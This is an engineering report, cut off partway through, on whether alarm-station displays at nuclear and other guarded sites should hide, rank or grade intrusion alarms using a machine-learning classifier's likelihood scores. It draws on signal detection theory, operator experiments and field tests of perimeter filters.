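# Graded likelihood alarm displays versus binary suppression of security alarms

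## How a security alarm reaches the operator, and where a classifier can intervene

Nuclear power plants and other guarded sites detect intruders with sensors on fences, at doors, in the ground and in cameras. When something disturbs a sensor, an alarm appears in a staffed room called the alarm station (at a nuclear site, the central alarm station). An operator there looks for the cause, usually on video, and sends guards if it is an intruder. Wind, rain, animals, staff going about their work and faulty equipment set off far more alarms than intruders do. Security staff call an alarm not caused by an intruder a nuisance alarm.

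Engineers have proposed putting a machine-learning classifier between the sensor and the operator. *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories (a US government research centre), describes one such system. A neural network recognises targets in single video frames and further algorithms analyse the sequence of frames, with the aim of reducing the number of alarms that reach the alarm station. A classifier like this can score each alarm by how closely it resembles a real intrusion.

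How the operator's screen should use the score is a separate and less settled question. The screen can hide alarms with low scores, rank alarms by score, or show every alarm with a mark for how likely it is to be real. These designs save the operator different amounts of work, and the choice between them determines whether the operator has any chance of noticing a real intruder who gets a low score by mistake.

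### The path of one alarm

*The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization of Physical Security Systems* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) sets the steps on a timeline. The sensor trips at T0. An operator examines the alarm, judges it valid at TA and passes it to the response force. The guards deploy and interrupt the intruder at TI, unless the intruder has already finished at TC. Fences and locked doors slow the intruder, but only the delay after T0 helps the site, because no guards are responding before the first alarm. The time between T0 and TA therefore reduces the time the guards have to reach the intruder. In the paper's worked example, which uses assumed values, one assessment takes 45 seconds and the guards need another 70.

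Security engineers call the operator's check of an alarm "assessment". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* explains that environmental factors can trip a sensor, so a nuclear plant has to establish whether each alarm is genuine. The operator can look through a camera that covers the alarm's zone. If the cause has left before the operator looks, a video capture system can replay the scene from the moment the sensor tripped. Guards in towers can look too, or an officer can go to the spot. The security force also learns from assessment how many intruders there are, where they are and what weapons they have. The operator then either sends the guards or closes the alarm.

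Planners often summarize the first half of this path as a probability of detection, which is the probability that the sensor trips multiplied by the probability that the operator correctly identifies the cause. With a sensor that catches 90% of intruders and an operator who is right 70% of the time, the site detects 63%. Bandlow and colleagues object that this formula assumes an operator who is always free and never ignores an alarm. They add a queue, in which alarms arrive at random and operators take them in order, and an extra delay for operators who have lost trust in the alarms (the cry-wolf effect). An operator who spends 45 seconds on each alarm can assess at most 1,920 a day. Their example site has 272 sensors and produces 2,720 alarms a day at the most sensitive setting. A lone operator never clears that queue, and the modelled probability that the guards arrive in time falls to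 zero.

A classifier acts after a sensor trips and before the operator looks at the alarm. It cannot detect an intruder who trips no sensor, and it saves the operator time only by changing which alarms they look at or in what order.

### Why most alarms are nuisances

Weather triggers security sensors more often than intruders do, because intruders are rare. Making a sensor sensitive enough to detect a careful intruder widens this gap, because it also picks up more of everything else. Bandlow and colleagues model this by having the alarm rate grow with the square of the sensor's detection probability, so a sensor that catches 30% of intruders produces about one alarm a day and one that catches 90% produces about ten. They had no operational data to fit the curve to, so its shape is an assumption, but it is uncontroversial that more sensitive sensors produce more alarms.

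*Reducing Nuisance Alarms* (Campus Security Today, 2022) uses "nuisance alarm" only for cases where the system works properly and something harmless sets it off, such as wind-blown vegetation or people and animals nearby. Many engineers use "false alarm" for an alarm caused by an equipment fault. This report calls both nuisance alarms, because the operator has to check the screen either way and because "false alarm" can then keep its meaning in signal detection theory.

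Published false alarm rates are few and vary widely. In *Video Analytics for Perimeter Violation Examined*, from the trade publication IPVM, an installer of video analytics says the best sites rarely saw more than one false alert per camera per month, while the hardest, with rain and reflected light, averaged no more than one per camera per night. *Alarm Management Explained*, a page from the security vendor Ambient.ai, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs sets a ceiling of one false alarm per sensor zone per month. At a site with 272 sensors, one false alarm per sensor per month would produce about 9 a day, and one per night would produce 272. The highest daily figure in the Sandia model is 2,720.

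None of these numbers was measured at a nuclear perimeter. The installer had an interest in defending its product, and its cameras already ran software that screens out harmless movement. The ceiling in a specification is what a buyer demands, which may not be what the buyer gets. The model's builders chose its rates as inputs. Any single figure for the nuisance alarm rate of a guarded site is therefore a guess that could be off by a factor of several hundred.

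### Scores, overlap and the cut-off

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for separating real events from harmless ones on imperfect evidence, and it applies directly to alarms. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives a compact account of it. Suppose a classifier has scored many past alarms and someone has since established what caused each one. When plotted, the scores of the nuisance alarms form one hump, and the scores of the intrusions form another further to the right. The humps overlap, so some harmless alarms score higher than some real ones.

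This example uses an invented site and classifier. The site's sensors raise 500 nuisance alarms a day, which is within the range in the Sandia model, and its operator takes 30 seconds to assess each alarm. The scores of nuisance alarms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0, and the scores of intrusions follow one with a mean of 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". A detector with a d′ of 0 cannot tell intrusions from nuisance alarms. A d′ of 3 is good, because a randomly chosen intrusion scores higher than a randomly chosen nuisance alarm about 98 times in 100.

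To act on a score, a designer picks a cut-off. In signal detection theory, an intrusion that scores above the cut-off is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. A nuisance alarm that scores above the cut-off is a false alarm, and one that scores below it is a correct rejection. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a larger d′.

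| Cut-off | Nuisance alarms below it | Daily assessment time for the rest | Intrusions below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.2 hours | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.1 hours | 0.13%, about 1 in 740 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 40 minutes | 2.3%, about 1 in 44 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 17 minutes | 6.7%, about 1 in 15 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 6 minutes | 15.9%, about 1 in 6 |

With a cut-off of 1.5, halfway between the two means, a screen that hides every alarm below the cut-off reduces the operator's daily load from about 4.2 hours to 17 minutes. It also hides about one intrusion in 15.

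Nuisance alarms bunch when the weather worsens, so the daily total understates the pressure on the operator. If 500 alarms are spread evenly over the day, the queue formula that Bandlow and colleagues use gives an average wait of about 3 seconds before a single operator can start on a new alarm. At 100 alarms an hour, the average wait rises to about 76 seconds, two and a half times as long as the assessment takes.

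Interpreting a score requires two more quantities. One is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is for an intrusion than for a nuisance alarm. In the example, the ratio for a score of x is e^(3x − 4.5). It is 1 at a score of 1.5, where the curves cross, so that score is not evidence either way. It is about 90 at a score of 3 and about 1/90 at a score of 0.

The base rate is the share of all alarms that are real intrusions. Suppose the invented site has one intrusion a year and 182,500 nuisance alarms. The odds that an alarm is real after scoring are the odds before scoring (1 to 182,500) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Even an alarm that scores 3, the average for a real intruder, is about 2,000 times as likely to be a nuisance as an intrusion. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms of a given kind that are real, is about 1 in 13,000 for all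 alarms above the cut-off of 1.5 and about 1 in 2.5 million for those below it. So a classifier can pass 93% of intrusions to the operator even though almost all the alarms it passes are nuisances. People often mistake the 93% for the positive predictive value.

Douer and Meyer give the textbook rule for setting the cut-off of a detector working alone. The best cut-off is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals the number of harmless cases per real one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Under this rule, 1.5 is the right cut-off for the invented site only if missing an intruder costs exactly as much as 182,500 needless assessments, or roughly 1,500 hours of one operator's time. A nuclear site would presumably put the cost of a miss far higher, which would lower the cut-off. But the rule depends on the base rate and the cost of a miss, and a site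 that has never had an intruder has measured neither.

The operator acts as a second detector. Douer and Meyer describe aided decisions as the joint work of two detectors, each with its own sensitivity and cut-off. An ideal operator uses the classifier's output to shift that cut-off, accepting weaker video evidence when the classifier marks an alarm as probable and requiring stronger evidence when it does not. This is the right policy on average, but it makes the operator more sceptical of real intrusions that the classifier has failed to mark as probable. The operator adds most when using different evidence from the classifier. If both rely on the same video clip, a blurred picture may mislead both.

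### Hiding, ranking and graded likelihood

Hiding means that the operator sees only the alarms above one cut-off. The rest are either deleted or kept where the operator can retrieve them, and designers of reactor control rooms already have names for both forms. Revision 3 of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (July 2020) uses "filtering" when unneeded alarms "are eliminated and are not available to the operators", and "suppression" when alarms are kept off the display "but can be accessed upon request". The guidelines warn that other authors treat the two words as synonyms, so "deletion" and "retrievable suppression" are safer terms. Revision 4 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced Revision 3, and its abstract lists no updates to the section on alarms apart from general edits for readability.

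Ranking keeps every alarm available on screen and uses the score to order the alarms or to sort them into a main and a secondary list. The NRC's nearest equivalent is dynamic priority coding, which groups alarms by priority and hides none. A graded likelihood display shows every alarm with one of several likelihood levels, such as "unlikely", "possible" or "probable". Researchers who test these displays in the laboratory call them likelihood alarm systems and compare them with binary alarm systems, which have two outputs, alarm or silence. A screen that hides low-scoring alarms is a binary alarm system to the operator.

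The NRC describes a drawback to each treatment. Deletion removes distraction, but the designer has to be certain that the processing works in all plant conditions. Retrievable suppression also removes distraction, but operators have to do extra work to see the hidden alarms. Priority coding hides nothing, so the operator has to sift the alarms by eye. The guidelines allow deletion only for alarms with no current significance to the crew, such as a low-pressure alarm from a pump on a system that the crew has taken out of service. Redundant or low-priority alarms should stay retrievable, and the plant should log all alarms, including those not displayed.

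The NRC wrote these rules for reactor control rooms, which differ from alarm stations in one important way. Control-room software can identify why the pump's pressure is low, whereas a low classifier score shows only that a perimeter alarm resembles past nuisance alarms. In the invented example, one intrusion in 15 resembles them closely enough to fall below the cut-off. Under a strict reading, a score alone could not meet the NRC's condition for deletion.

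Some of the guidance rests on an experiment reported in full in the NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). Six two-person crews of professional reactor operators each worked through 16 simulated runs at the Halden research centre in Norway. In some runs the less important alarms were suppressed but retrievable, and in others they appeared on a separate low-priority display. Operators preferred suppression. They found little of use in the low-priority list and worried that someone in a hurry might read the wrong list. They did not want alarms deleted, mainly because the processing logic might not be fully correct and could remove an important one, according to the NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000).

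This is evidence of what twelve operators preferred, and the measures of plant and crew performance barely differed between designs. An earlier study had found the opposite preference, which led the NRC to leave the choice between suppression and prioritisation open. A larger limitation for security alarms is that the crews never identified an important alarm that the processing had removed. As far as anyone could tell, the software was never wrong, so the experiment could not show which design helps an operator when the software makes a mistake.

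### Three ways to miss an intruder

A filter miss is a real intrusion that the classifier scores as a probable nuisance. An operator miss is a real event that did appear on the operator's screen and on which the operator did not act. A joint miss is a real event to which nobody responds, whichever of the two failed. Joint misses are the ones that matter to the site, and a small formula connects them to the design of the display. Call f the share of intrusions with low scores. Call m-low the probability that nobody acts on an intrusion with a low score, and m-high the same probability for an intrusion with a high score. Then

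joint miss rate = f × m-low + (1 − f) × m-high.

In the invented example, f is 6.7%. Deletion fixes m-low at 100%, and retrievable suppression leaves it at 100% unless somebody opens the list and assesses the alarms in it. Ranking and graded likelihood displays give the operator a chance to lower m-low, but they also show the same operator hundreds of extra nuisance alarms a day, which may worsen the response to high-scoring alarms.

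Under this formula, if operators catch half of the low-scoring intrusions that a graded display shows them, the display does better than hiding low-scoring alarms as long as the added clutter raises m-high by less than about 3.6 percentage points. If they catch one in ten, the limit falls to 0.7 percentage points.

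## The case for hiding low-scoring alarms

If low-scoring alarms are hidden, operators will miss the intrusions that score low. Advocates of hiding expect a larger gain among high-scoring intrusions, because operators who see fewer alarms should miss fewer of them.

Engineers who build alarm filters start from the limits of operators' attention. An operator can assess only so many alarms in a shift, and every nuisance alarm takes time that a real one may need. After hundreds of nuisance alarms, the operator also expects the next one to be a nuisance and checks it late or not at all. Russell, Stern and Blemel (2022) give this as a reason for their own filter in *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"*. They argue that high nuisance alarm rates can impair operators, so a system should direct attention to imminent threats and postpone decisions that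 can wait for more information. Once the filter has removed the nuisance alarms, any alarm that appears warrants a response.

The case for hiding low-scoring alarms holds only if nuisance alarms make people stop responding and a filter can remove them without also removing alarms for many intrusions.

### The cry-wolf effect

The best evidence on whether people stop responding to alarms comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with 256 students. Each student ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies by mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of finished product. A red light meant that a container might be faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and gave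 false alarms on 40% of good ones, a d′ of 1.09. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which moved the positive predictive value from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. The table shows what they did in the second of two blocks of 100 containers. "Nearly all" means at least 90% of alarms. The split between mixed responding and ignoring in the three lowest groups follows from the reported test statistics.

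| Alarms that were real | Participants | Answered nearly all | Mixed | Ignored nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 30% | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 12 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 70% | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The scoring explains much of this apparently strong support for hiding. Students lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm, so when fewer than half the alarms were real, they scored best by ignoring them all. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, which earned points too. At a nuclear site, a miss is far worse than a needless check. Alarm station operators can also look at video, while these students had nothing to look at.

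In the second experiment, 80 new participants could spend about eight seconds calling up a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. In the group where nine alarms in ten were false, students checked almost every alarm and made the right decision on 98% of them. Nobody in the two groups with the most false alarms ignored nearly all alarms. But checking reduced the number of supply orders students completed in the three groups with the lowest predictive values, to about 61 from about 75 in the first experiment. The third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, but this changed little, and 3 of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms.

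The fourth experiment kept the quick check and added a third task. The group for whom 10% of alarms were real now ignored most alarms, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. When 30% were real, checking was still the most common response. Manzey and colleagues conclude that easy checks and a moderate workload can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect.

An alarm station resembles the last three experiments more than the first, so false alarms alone probably won't make its operators stop looking, but false alarms combined with too much other work may. That still supports using a filter to reduce work. The evidence on that combination is thin, though. Only 12 students faced both the heavier workload and the highest rate of false alarms, and only for one block of 100 containers. A tenth of their alarms were real, whereas an operator may go a whole career without a real one.

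The experiments also give reason to doubt that an alarm that passes the filter will deserve a response. When participants could not check alarms, they answered them reliably only if 70% or more were real. At the invented site from the previous section, which has one intrusion a year, a cut-off of 1.5 raises the positive predictive value about fourteenfold, but only to 1 in 13,000. To let through just one nuisance alarm a year, the cut-off would have to rise to about 4.4, which would hide 92% of intrusions. Passing 93% of intrusions at that cut-off would require a d′ of about 5.9, and the invented classifier has a d′ of 3. With an ordinary classifier, operators will see fewer alarms but will still be right to doubt every one.

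### From sensor trip to screen or log

Sandia's *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* describes how a filter would handle an alarm. When a sensor trips, the system sends the video leading up to the alarm to a classifier instead of alerting the operator directly. The software cuts the clip into short windows, for instance ten frames taken at every fifth frame. A neural network trained on a wide variety of images converts each frame into a list of numbers describing its visual features. Two other networks then process the lists in order, so they can use movement as well as appearance. Each produces a probability that the clip shows a person, and the average of the two is the score.

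The system then routes the alarm by score. If the classifier gives high confidence that the alarm is a nuisance, the system logs it without displaying it, which keeps a record of hidden alarms, as the reactor operators at Halden wanted. If the confidence is lower, the operator sees the alarm with the software's best guess and can correct it. A high-confidence detection of an intruder alerts the operator at once. The Sandia design therefore hides only the lowest band of scores and works like a graded display for the middle band.

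Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which Sandia has developed with Management Sciences, filters earlier in the process. *Deliberate Motion Analytics* (Blemel, 2024) describes sensors that stream their data straight to the algorithm, which tracks whatever moves, discards events that do not look like an intruder, and sends its own alarms to the alarm station. DMA can combine radar, video and other sensors, and it uses a person's purposeful movement to tell intruders from weather, moving fences and foliage.

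Combining sensors adds new evidence, which can increase d′ and so reduce both nuisance alarms and misses. Raising a cut-off can reduce nuisance alarms but not misses. A claim of fewer nuisance alarms is therefore not enough to tell whether d′ increased or the cut-off was raised.

### What filters have achieved since 1990

In *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms in Multiple Phenomenology Perimeter Protection Systems*, Sanders (1990) tested a neural-network processor on a perimeter that combined ported coaxial cable with microwave sensors. In 120 events, the processor detected every intrusion, with a nuisance alarm probability of 0.1. The events included large animals and vehicles as nuisance sources, so fewer than 120 were intrusions.

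Researchers applied deep learning to the problem much later. *Physical security assessment with convolutional neural network transfer learning* (Stubbs, Birch and colleagues, 2017) applied it to single video frames, and the Sandia work of 2018 extended it to sequences. The 2018 team tested on fence-line footage from day and night and from sun and rain, with animals and with people walking, running and rolling. The best version classified 93.1% of clips correctly, which was worse than the single-frame method. The team writes that a security system would ideally have no false negatives, but it gives the miss rates only as curves on a graph. The accuracy figure cannot replace them, because it combines missed people with false alarms.

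The most striking reductions come from Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA). *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) and *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) report the tests below and judge some of them against US Department of Energy (DOE) requirements.

| Test | Nuisance alarms without and with DMA | Missed intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, July to December 2015 | over 150,000; 1 | no count; detection exceeded DOE requirements |
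| Desert ground beyond the fence, 28 hours | over 150,000; 0 | 0 in 140 staged attempts |
| Pilot at a nuclear plant, 15 days in the rainy season of 2022 | thousands from rain and hundreds from birds; 0 from rain and under 1 a day from birds | no count |

The figures without DMA are for the output of radar and video software before any filtering. No site would send an operator 150,000 alarms in 28 hours, or one every two-thirds of a second, so the reduction looks larger than it would against an ordinary fence sensor. Oddly, the same round number is given for both six months and 28 hours. The desert site may have been far noisier, but the totals are probably rough. At another pilot, wildlife set off more alarms than DOE allows for a two-fence perimeter, even with the filter.

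The test recorded no misses in 140 attempts, 35 each by walkers, runners, hands-and-knees crawlers and belly crawlers. If the true detection probability is p, the chance of 35 detections in a row is p³⁵, which falls below 5% only when p is below about 0.92. Russell's figure of 92% at a 95% confidence level comes from this calculation. The test therefore does not rule out a system that misses about one intruder in 12. The invented classifier, which hides one intrusion in 15 at a cut-off of 1.5, would complete 35 attempts without a miss about 9% of the time.

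Russell reports 95 drone test flights in which the team combined each of three commercial radars with a passive radio-frequency detector. Nuisance alarms fell from 60, 509 and 33 a day to 2, 4 and 2, while detection rose from 23% to 42%, from 54% to 67% and from 80% to 88%. This is good evidence that fusing sensors can reduce nuisance alarms and misses at the same time. But even the best combination missed about one flight in eight, so a system that raises few alarms may still be missing a lot.

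As of April 2026, DMA still had to complete a vulnerability assessment and win regulators' acceptance, and its developers expected to finish commercialising it in September 2028. The longest test in the table ran for six months.

Moving a filter to a new site is also difficult. The model may have to work on a different fence, with another cable layout and other background noise, and with few labelled examples from the new site, so good results on one perimeter are weak evidence of how well it will work on the next. *DUPLE* (2025), a classifier for fibre-optic perimeter sensors, is an attempt to address this problem.

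Other recent claims concern false alarms more than intrusions. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a drop in false fire alarms from 52% to 4%, mainly from requiring a detection to persist over several frames. This rule can also discard a real event that is visible only briefly. Spotter Global (2025), a vendor of perimeter security systems, advertises at least 80% fewer false alarms. Such a figure means little without the matching miss rate. The invented classifier, with a d′ of 3, can dismiss 84% of nuisance alarms while hiding 2.3% of intrusions, but one with a d′ of 1 would hide half the intrusions to dismiss the same share.

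### The fail-safe objection

Engineers try to make safety equipment fail safe, meaning that a fault should cause an unnecessary stop or a false alarm and never an undetected danger. Hiding low-scoring alarms seems to break this rule, because the software can withhold an alarm after the sensor has detected an intruder. Operators often miss things because they are tired or busy, and the next operator may do better, whereas a classifier that misjudges one kind of intrusion is likely to misjudge it every time.

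Defenders of hiding can reply that every detector already has a cut-off, and that regulators accept the misses this causes. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) summarises the NRC's guidance for perimeter alarms, which recommends a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. A site can demonstrate this with 30 detections in 30 tests. Under another option, a sensor passes if it succeeds in 50 of 52 weekly tests. Since the guidance already tolerates some misses, a filter could be one more source of them.

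A filter's misses add to the sensor's. If a sensor catches 90% of intruders and a separate filter passes 93% of those, the site detects 84%, which is below the target. A filter fits within the guidance only if the sensor detects more intruders than the target requires or the filter hides almost no real intrusions. This is less of a problem for DMA, because its tests measure the sensors and the algorithm together.

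The other reply is that showing every alarm does not fail safe either, because a flooded operator already misses intruders. In one laboratory comparison, discussed in a later section, a conservative binary alarm system produced the fewest misses. Whether hiding helps depends on how much the flood impairs the operator. Suppose an operator with no filter misses 30% of intrusions, as in the planning example with a 70% chance of correct assessment. A cut-off of 1.5 hides 6.7% of intrusions, so hiding does better if the lighter load brings the operator's misses on the remaining alarms below 25%. If the unfiltered operator misses only 5%, hiding cannot do better, because the filter alone loses more than that.

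A cut-off of 0 is much easier to justify, because it halves the operator's work while hiding one intrusion in 740. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of similar filters in computer security, likewise concludes that the cut-off should be conservative because missing an attack is worse than showing a false alarm.

Some alarm stations should receive few enough alarms for an operator to assess every one. According to Horowitz, the NRC guidance also recommends limiting alarms with no identifiable cause and alarms with a known harmless cause to one of each per zone per day. The traditional perimeter that Russell and colleagues use for comparison, a square with 400-metre sides, has 17 zones. If it met those limits, it would produce at most 34 nuisance alarms a day, or 17 minutes of work at 30 seconds each. Hiding low-scoring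 alarms would help little there, except perhaps in a storm. Sensors that watch the area beyond the fence can produce far more alarms. At 30 seconds each, one person could have assessed about 2% of the raw alarms in the 28-hour desert test. A site that wants such sensors has to let software discard most of their alarms.

Operators at a real site have also missed intruders who set off alarms. In July 2012 three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12, a US site that stores highly enriched uranium, and reached the outside of the storage building. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes an officer who silenced a local alarm without looking outside. A senior official told the inspectors that false alarms, together with heavy reliance on stopgaps for broken equipment, may have made the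 guards complacent. The problem continued after the breach, and in a later audit by the same office (2015), Y-12's alarm station operators said that repeated nuisance alarms kept them from working efficiently.

The Y-12 break-in shows that displaying an alarm does not guarantee a response, but it is weaker evidence that a filter would have helped. The link to false alarms is one official's opinion. An important camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months, so a video classifier would have had no clip from it to score. Another camera showed the trespassers breaching the barriers, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Software that marked people in the picture might have helped the officer notice them, without hiding any alarms.

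## The case for ranking alarms

Ranking uses the same score as hiding but removes no alarms. The software lists alarms by how likely they are to be real, most likely first, and the operator works down the list as far as time allows. On a calm day the operator checks every alarm, while in a storm they may check only the first part of the list, where the alarms most likely to be real are. A fixed cut-off hides the same share of intrusions on both days.

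Designers can build a ranked display in two ways. A continuously sorted queue places each new alarm according to its score, with no boundary between important and unimportant alarms. The other design sends alarms above a cut-off to a main list and the rest to a secondary list that stays on screen, usually in order of arrival. The secondary list differs from retrievable suppression only in that the operator does not have to call it up. At the invented site, a cut-off of 1.5 would send about 33 of the 500 daily nuisance alarms to the main list and 467 to the secondary one.

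### Forty alarms at once

Suppose a gust shakes the fence at the invented site and 40 alarms arrive together, one of them a real intrusion. At 30 seconds each, the operator can assess 10 alarms in five minutes and all 40 in 20 minutes. If the operator takes them in random order, there is a 75% chance that the intrusion won't be assessed within the first five minutes.

If the classifier, with its d′ of 3, sorts the list, the intrusion falls outside the top ten only when at least ten of the 39 nuisance alarms score higher. The tenth-highest of 39 nuisance scores is typically about 0.7, and an intrusion scores lower than that about 1% of the time. The table shows the share of intrusions that the operator does not assess within five minutes, for this burst and for a larger one.

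| How the operator works | 40 alarms together | 200 alarms together |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 75% | 95% |
| Alarms below 1.5 hidden, the rest in random order | 7% | 32% |
| Sorted by score, d′ of 3 | 1% | 9% |
| Sorted by score, d′ of 1 | 38% | 74% |

In the smaller burst, hiding alarms leaves the operator with three or four to check, which takes about two minutes, but the intrusions among the hidden alarms are missed. Ranking brings about five in six of those intrusions to the operator within the five minutes. A poor classifier spoils this advantage, as the last row of the table shows.

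In a long alarm storm, new alarms with high scores keep going ahead of old ones with low scores. At 100 alarms an hour, the operator is busy 83% of the time. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 12.5 / (1 − 0.83a)² seconds, where a is the share of alarms with a higher score. The top-ranked alarm waits about 12 seconds, one in the middle 37 seconds, and one at the bottom seven and a half minutes. If the operator handled alarms in order of arrival, each would wait about a minute and a quarter on average. Compared with that, sorting delays an intrusion only if it scores below roughly 70% of the nuisance alarms. This happens to about 1 intrusion in 5,000 with a d′ of 3, and about 1 in 17 with a d′ of 1.

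These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of ranking because they assume that the operator never pauses and always follows the list, and that intrusion scores follow the bell curve. A classifier that consistently gives one kind of intrusion low scores would put all intrusions of that kind at the bottom of the list, where the wait is longest.

Ranking tolerates a uniform shift in scores better than a fixed cut-off does. If fog lowers every score by 1, a cut-off of 1.5 hides 31% of intrusions instead of 7%, but the sorted order stays the same. The order does change when conditions affect some alarms more than others. Basso and Davey's *An Approach for Improving Alarm Prioritization Analysis* describes a similar problem in Canadian reactors, where engineers fixed each alarm's priority for full-power operation. Those priorities often do not fit other operating states, so staff have to reassess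 in real time which alarms matter.

### A late assessment is a miss

Each second an alarm waits in the queue leaves the guards one second less to respond. In an example from Bandlow and colleagues, the barriers hold an intruder for six minutes and ten seconds after the first alarm and the guards need 70 seconds to respond, so the operator must finish the assessment within five minutes. If the intrusion is eleventh on the list, the operator recognises the intruder and sends the guards, but they arrive too late.

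A joint miss therefore has to include a response that comes too late. In the formula for the joint miss rate, m-low for a ranked list covers both the low-scoring intrusions that the operator does not reach in time and those that the operator reaches and dismisses. Whether ranking effectively removes alarms thus depends on the site. If the barriers hold for 25 minutes, the operator can clear all 40 alarms and still leave the guards more than enough time to respond. If they hold for only six minutes, ranking has the same effect as hiding every alarm below the tenth, because the operator cannot reach those alarms in time for the guards to respond.

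A display can rank alarms by more than likelihood. According to the NRC's review of alarm research, the system in the control rooms of France's N4 reactors sorts alarms first by how long operators have to act. Red alarms need action within 5 to 15 minutes and yellow ones can wait longer, while the plant handles anything more urgent automatically. A security alarm station could likewise move up the alarms that leave guards the least time, even if their likelihood scores are only moderate.

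### What a rank leaves out

A rank compares an alarm only with the others on the list at that moment, so even a weak alarm can come first on a quiet night. An alarm that scores 1 would come about seventh in the burst of 40 and first on many quiet nights, although the evidence is the same both times. A score of 1 is more than four times as probable for a nuisance alarm as for an intrusion. Operators who learn in storms that first place deserves attention will overreact to it on quiet nights. Operators who mostly work quiet nights may learn that first place means little, which is the cry-wolf effect again. A main list with a fixed cut-off avoids some of this, because an alarm has to reach a certain score to appear there. Printing a likelihood level beside the rank would avoid more, but the screen would then also be a graded likelihood display.

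Sorting by score can also separate alarms that belong together. Two neighbouring zones that trip one after the other suggest something moving along the fence, but a sorted list may put them a dozen lines apart. Reactor operators in the experiment described next objected to having many separate lists for a related reason. The lists made it hard to see the order in which alarms had come in, which the operators relied on to work out what was going wrong.

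### The Halden experiment

The Halden study mentioned earlier is the most direct comparison of ranking with hiding. It compared a separate low-priority list with retrievable suppression. According to the NRC's full report, the twelve operators came from the Loviisa plant in Finland and averaged about ten years of control-room experience. The simulator's model was closely linked to the one Loviisa uses to train its staff.

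Software reduced the alarms by rule, at two levels. The first picked out nuisance alarms, such as those from equipment that was not running, and cut the total by about 50%. The second also picked out redundant alarms, such as a high-level alarm when the alarm for an even higher level had already gone off, and cut the total by about 75%. The researchers combined these levels, and a baseline with no reduction, with three displays: tiles in fixed positions, a smaller set of tiles with message lists, and alarms built into diagrams of the plant. In runs with a low-priority list, less important alarms appeared silently on separate screens.

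Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight. Each crew used each combination in one simple and one complex scenario, for 96 trials in all. The scenarios included a turbine trip, a ruptured steam generator tube and the loss of the main transformer in heavy snow. The team recorded the state of the plant, and an expert scored the crew's detections and actions against an ideal response. The team also stopped each trial three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators what the plant was doing.

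Every crew detected and handled every disturbance, and the index of plant performance did not differ between designs. Crews scored better on the expert's scale with 75% of alarms removed than with 50% removed (76 against 68), but they did about as well with none removed, which puzzled the researchers. Keeping the less important alarms in view made no reported difference to those scores. With half the alarms removed, operators rated the low-priority list as slightly more work than suppression (39 against 37), but with three-quarters removed they rated suppression as more work (41 against 37).

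When the software suppressed the less important alarms, operators knew more about the state of the plant early in a scenario, but less late in it, than they did without suppression. Perhaps they lost track of events that a visible list would have reminded them of, but the researchers offered no firm explanation and found no harm on the other measures. They also ran many statistical tests with a lenient threshold and warned that some effects would be spurious.

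The operators' opinions were much clearer. Ten of the twelve preferred suppression to the low-priority list. Ten preferred the largest reduction in alarms, and all twelve ranked no reduction last. They thought the low-priority list was of little use and could distract them. They liked having every alarm available to check that events were unfolding as expected, for instance after a reactor shutdown, but preferred to call up that information when they needed it.

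This counts against a secondary list, though less than the vote suggests. The rules at Halden set aside alarms that were irrelevant or told the crew something they already knew, so a list of them held little of interest, whereas the secondary list at an alarm station could include an alarm caused by an intruder. The Halden operators could also follow a fault on trend graphs and plant diagrams, which the researchers thought was one reason the alarm designs made so little difference. An alarm station operator who skips an alarm may have no other instrument that would show the intruder.

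An older Japanese experiment, by Fujita, is more favourable to ranking. Nine crews of three used a system that coloured alarms red, yellow or green by priority. They identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary system, but in three of four scenarios they detected a second fault sooner. The ordinary system did not rank alarms, so the result supports ranking over an unsorted display but does not test it against hiding alarms. Earlier Halden experiments tested hiding with software that deleted about half the alarms, and found little effect on performance. The crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario and 51% of those late in one, and none of the displays prevented the drop.

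### Alarms out of view

A ranked list only helps with alarms that the operator reaches, and a long list does not fit on one screen. The Halden operators disliked having alarms off screen and were reluctant to scroll to them. Most gave up scrolling when the workload rose, which is also when a ranked list would be longest.

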